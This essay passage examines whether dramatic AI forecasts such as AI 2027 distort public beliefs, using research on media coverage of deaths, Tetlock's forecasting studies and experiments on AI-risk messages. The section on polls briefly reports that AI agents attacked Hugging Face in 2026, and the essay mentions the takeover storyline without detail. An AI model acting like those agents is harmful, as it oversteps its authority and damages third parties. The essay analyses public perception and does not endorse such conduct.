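The audience figures for AI scenarios and forecasts have too many gaps to show whether circulation distorts readers' picture of AI, and METR's chart shows that sober work can reach a large audience. Better evidence comes from news about causes of death. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) counted the deaths reported in 184 days of a local Oregon newspaper. Suicide killed more Americans than homicide, but the newspaper reported 278 homicides and only 29 suicides, and gave the homicides more than 14 times as much space.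 It reported 36 deaths from tornadoes, which killed about 90 Americans a year, and none from diabetes, which killed about 39,000.

In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed these data together with later studies from Germany and Switzerland. Pachur also had 250 people rate how dramatic (sensational or violent) they found each cause of death. Although the media had changed a great deal since the 1970s, they over-represented dramatic causes in all three countries.

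A preference this persistent probably extends to AI, although editors who choose which deaths to report are not doing quite the same thing as people who share an essay about 2027. The size of the preference for AI is unknown, and the argument depends heavily on it. If each dramatic future in the example had four times as many readers as a calm one, instead of 30 times as many, dramatic futures would account for half of all exposure.

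### Famous forecasters and accurate ones

Extra circulation would do little harm if the most popular forecasts were also the best. The main evidence that they are not comes from Tetlock, who followed 284 experts for about 20 years, until 2003. He typically gave them three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and asked how likely each was. Some accounts credit him with about 28,000 predictions and others with 82,000, probably because the higher figure counts each outcome separately.

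Begley reports in *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong* that qualifications, politics and access to secret information made no difference to experts' accuracy, but that the experts whom the media celebrated most did worst. Tetlock himself, as quoted in *The Limits of Expertise*, made the narrower claim that experts in demand were "more overconfident than their colleagues who eked out existences far from the limelight".

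An overconfident expert can still be good at picking the most likely outcome. Suppose two experts each predict the winners of ten elections and get seven right, but one claimed to be 70% sure each time and the other 95%. They are equally good at picking winners, but only the second is overconfident. A reader could still learn from the second expert's predictions by trusting the stated confidence less.

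Tetlock explains this by distinguishing hedgehogs, experts who organise everything around one big idea, from foxes, who draw on many small ones. He told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs provide better sound bites because they make unequivocal predictions, while foxes keep saying "however". Foxes were more accurate. If this explanation is right, producers prefer to book people whose style goes with worse forecasts, and fame itself needn't make anyone a worse forecaster.

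The economist Bryan Caplan objected in *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock had deliberately left out easy questions, which made experts in general look bad. This is a fair complaint about Tetlock's well-known finding that experts barely beat random guessing. It weakens the comparison between famous and obscure experts much less, because both groups had to answer hard questions.

Hedgehogs make more than their share of spectacularly far-sighted predictions. Tetlock's example is Winston Churchill. People remember that he recognised the danger from Nazi Germany as early as 1933, but forget that he was also badly wrong about self-government for India and compared Gandhi to Hitler.

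Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can even be a sign of poor judgment. An invented example shows why. Suppose that a financial crash occurs in one year out of 20, and that half of all forecasters are careful while the other half overreact to every bad sign:

| | Careful | Overreacting |
|---|---|---|
| Share who predict the crash | 10% | 40% |
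| False alarms in the other 19 years | 1% of years | 30% of years |
| Average number of years they get wrong | About 1 | About 6 |

Eighty percent of the forecasters who predicted the crash are overreactors, so a journalist who looks for "the person who saw it coming" will usually find someone with a poor overall record.

Real forecasts fit this pattern. Denrell and Fang studied three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the Wall Street Journal. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the experts who had big successes by defying the consensus were the worst forecasters in the long run.

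Kokotajlo's reputation partly depends on a forecast that looked extreme in 2021. But that scenario contained many predictions, and his supporters and critics have examined its misses as well as its hits. He also revises his forecasts every few months, which is more like a fox. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock calculated that when events surprised them, foxes changed their minds about 59% as much as they should have and hedgehogs only 19%. An author can therefore write a dramatic story and still think like a fox, although most readers of the story will never see the revisions.

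The record on AI so far doesn't suggest that the popular scenario was worse than sober forecasts. When the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in AI 2027, its own scenario, it estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario described, and later said "more like 75%". At those rates, events that take a year in the scenario take about 18 or 16 months in reality, so a reader who trusted only AI 2027 would have expected too much by now. The Forecasting Research Institute, however, found that the median expert on its panel seemed to be underestimating progress, and relying only on that forecast would probably have led readers to expect too little.

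This comparison is limited because the AI Futures Project assessed its own work, and nobody can yet assess the part of AI 2027 in which AI takes over. But the critic only has to show that popularity is a poor guide to quality, not that popular forecasts are worse than others. Kokotajlo's two scenarios support that claim. His 2021 scenario turned out mostly right, but for years few people outside the field read it, while AI 2027 had almost a million visitors before anyone could check it.

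Readers could also protect themselves by consulting several confident experts who disagree. Collins notes that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because the hedgehogs' extreme errors partly cancelled out. This works only if the errors point in different directions, so a reader gains little from averaging five stories that all have superintelligence arriving within three years.

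### Do people notice what is missing?

Readers could avoid the distortion if they knew that dramatic texts circulate more widely and allowed for it. The classic source for the claim that people don't is Lichtenstein and colleagues, who asked 74 people in Oregon to estimate how many Americans died each year from 40 causes, after giving them the figure for one other cause as a starting point. The participants thought floods killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed about nine times as many. They gave nearly the same estimate for homicide and strokes, though strokes killed 11 times as many.

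The researchers then tried to correct these errors. They warned a new group that news coverage and vivid memories make some causes of death seem more common than they are, but this group did no better than people who weren't warned. Finally, they showed participants 19 earlier answers, told them all were seriously wrong and asked for better ones. Among people who had also received an explanation of the bias, only 54% of the new answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52% among those who hadn't.

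This seems to suggest that a disclaimer won't fix the problem, but Pachur found that the original result doesn't hold up well. In the German and Swiss studies, people did not overestimate dramatic causes of death more than undramatic ones, even though the media still over-reported the dramatic ones. Across all three studies, the data fitted "no difference" about seven times as well as they fitted a difference. Most of the other studies he found, which asked for estimates but didn't measure news coverage, also showed no sign of the bias.

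People's estimates followed what had happened to their relatives, friends and acquaintances more closely than what was in the news. Pachur suggests that people may discount vivid examples from the media because they doubt that the examples are representative. He compared only how people ranked the causes, which could hide smaller errors. He doesn't deny that the media influence what people worry about.

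His result may not carry over to all AI scenarios. Someone who reads that AI is about to destroy office jobs can consider whether any of their friends who work in offices have been replaced. Readers have no comparable experience of superintelligence. If people correct for the news by consulting their own experience, they should be much better at correcting a story about jobs than one about extinction. No study has tested this directly.

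Partly correcting for circulation may not be enough either. Suppose a reader in the earlier example suspects that dramatic texts attract more readers, so she gives each one a tenth of the weight of a calm one. The 600 units of dramatic exposure shrink to 60, compared with 80 for the rest, and she concludes that 43% of published futures are dramatic. That is much closer than 88% but still more than twice the true figure. To get it right, she would have to know that dramatic texts have 30 times as many readers, a ratio that even researchers can't measure for real scenarios.

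### What reading about AI risk changes

Several experiments have tested whether reading about dangers from AI changes people's views. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views, and found little or no effect. But they also gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society. They analysed the answers of 97 people who passed a reading test.

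After reading the packet, people were less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe. The evidence for both changes was very strong. Their views about whether AI would replace human workers barely changed, and the result for fear of losing control of AI was inconclusive. Oddly, the warnings of catastrophe had a clearer effect on general attitudes than on concern about loss of control, one of the main routes to catastrophe.

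Hou and colleagues compared these people only with their own answers from the start of the same session, which took 38 minutes on average. They asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, so some of the change in those answers may come from the questions. They asked the same question about society both times, so that result is more reliable. They also paid people to read the packet and checked that they had understood it, which no website can do, and they didn't follow them up later.

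Specialists seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading texts on AI safety, but the change was too small to rule out chance. This fits the Harvard event, where newcomers raised their estimates of the risk far more than people who already knew the subject. If popular scenarios distort beliefs, they probably do so among people who have read little else about AI.

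A story can also make a danger feel closer without changing what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), about 1,900 people took part in two experiments on cuts to science funding and attacks on satellites. Some wrote a story with an AI system about their own lives in such a future, while others read an expert's account. The danger felt closer to the story writers, by about 0.36 to 0.38 standard deviations across the two experiments. At that size, the average story writer felt the danger was closer than roughly 64% of those who read the expert's account did.

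The effect on policy views was much less consistent. Compared with the expert's account, writing a story shifted views by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. Neither topic was AI risk, and helping to write a story about oneself is very different from reading one about a fictional company. Even so, the experiments give reason not to assume that a vivid scenario changed its readers' policy views.

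Detailed scenarios can mislead careful people in another way. Tetlock asked some of his experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 100%, as they should. He then split the question into many specific scenarios, with different election results, referendum outcomes and economic conditions. According to Collins, the probabilities then added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for the foxes. Each story seemed plausible on its own, and the open-minded foxes were the most willing to believe all of them. When the experts adjusted their figures to total 100%, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

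AI 2027 has only two endings, and its readers aren't filling in a table of probabilities. But someone who reads a dozen incompatible AI scenarios and finds each of them "quite likely" could make the mistake of giving them probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

### Do distant dangers crowd out present ones?

Critics of extinction warnings often worry more that the warnings distract people than that they create false beliefs. *Big bang, low bar* reports that in 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the risks that AI already poses. If people can worry about only so much, a frightening story about 2030 might make them care less about biased software or job losses today.

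Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether news about AI's existential risks distracts people from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with opening sentences about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

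Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. People thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had seen.

In one contrary result, from the second experiment, people who saw the existential headlines expected immediate harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. A third experiment, with 4,800 people, measured the same thing and found no effect, so the earlier result was probably due to chance.

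Hoes called the existential risks "sci-fi doom" when she announced the findings. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to the phrase but treats it as a sign that any bias she had would have favoured the opposite result.

The experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines doesn't make individuals care less about present harms. They can't show what months of exposure would do, and they don't cover institutions, where the competition for time is more direct. A Senate committee that spends its only AI hearing of the month on rogue agents has no time left for biased hiring software, even if every senator cares about both.

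Campaigners have a different reason to doubt that extinction stories change priorities. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such messages haven't led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, whose marketers specialise in this kind of message, so the foundation has an interest in the conclusion. But if it is right, the most dramatic scenarios may shift the public's priorities less than their critics fear.

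### Polls and real incidents

Concern about AI has probably risen, though few polls have repeated the same questions over several years. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a few that did, and they found growing concern about risks. Other surveys consistently find more Americans concerned than excited about AI. These results don't show that dramatic scenarios caused the concern, because hundreds of millions of people began using chatbots over the same years and could form their own opinions.

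The events of 2026 make the effect of scenarios even harder to isolate. OpenAI's agents actually attacked Hugging Face, and in September David Shor measured a jump in AI's importance to voters after Coxon's resignation. That jump has mixed causes, because the resignation made news largely because Coxon warned about extinction.

All the experiments on AI messages described here took place before the attack. People who have since heard about it might find a scenario about rogue AI more believable than the participants did. They might also be so worried already that another frightening story would make little difference.

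### How much of the argument survives

The critic's claims that drama attracts coverage and that popularity is a poor guide to accuracy are well supported. The claim that readers fail to correct for this is much weaker. Its best-known evidence didn't replicate, although readers have no personal experience of superintelligence against which to check what they read. Reading about AI risk changes some beliefs, at least immediately afterward, but the best experiment found no reliable sign that it draws concern away from present harms.

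Even without the weaker premises, the argument suggests that people who rely on whatever reaches them are likely to get a poor idea of the range of published views, though it can't show that popular scenarios have made the public too afraid of AI. Such readers may think that most researchers expect a sudden takeover, or that everyone who worries about AI expects one in 2027. These mistakes can matter even if the danger is real, for instance when an official assumes that the whole field supports a proposal.

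Researchers could measure distortion without knowing what AI will do. They could ask people what share of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, then compare the guesses with the survey's result of 38 to 51%. If people who had read only popular scenarios typically guessed 90%, circulation would be a plausible cause. If they typically guessed 45%, they would have a fairly accurate picture of expert opinion on this question, even if the scenarios they had read were dramatic.
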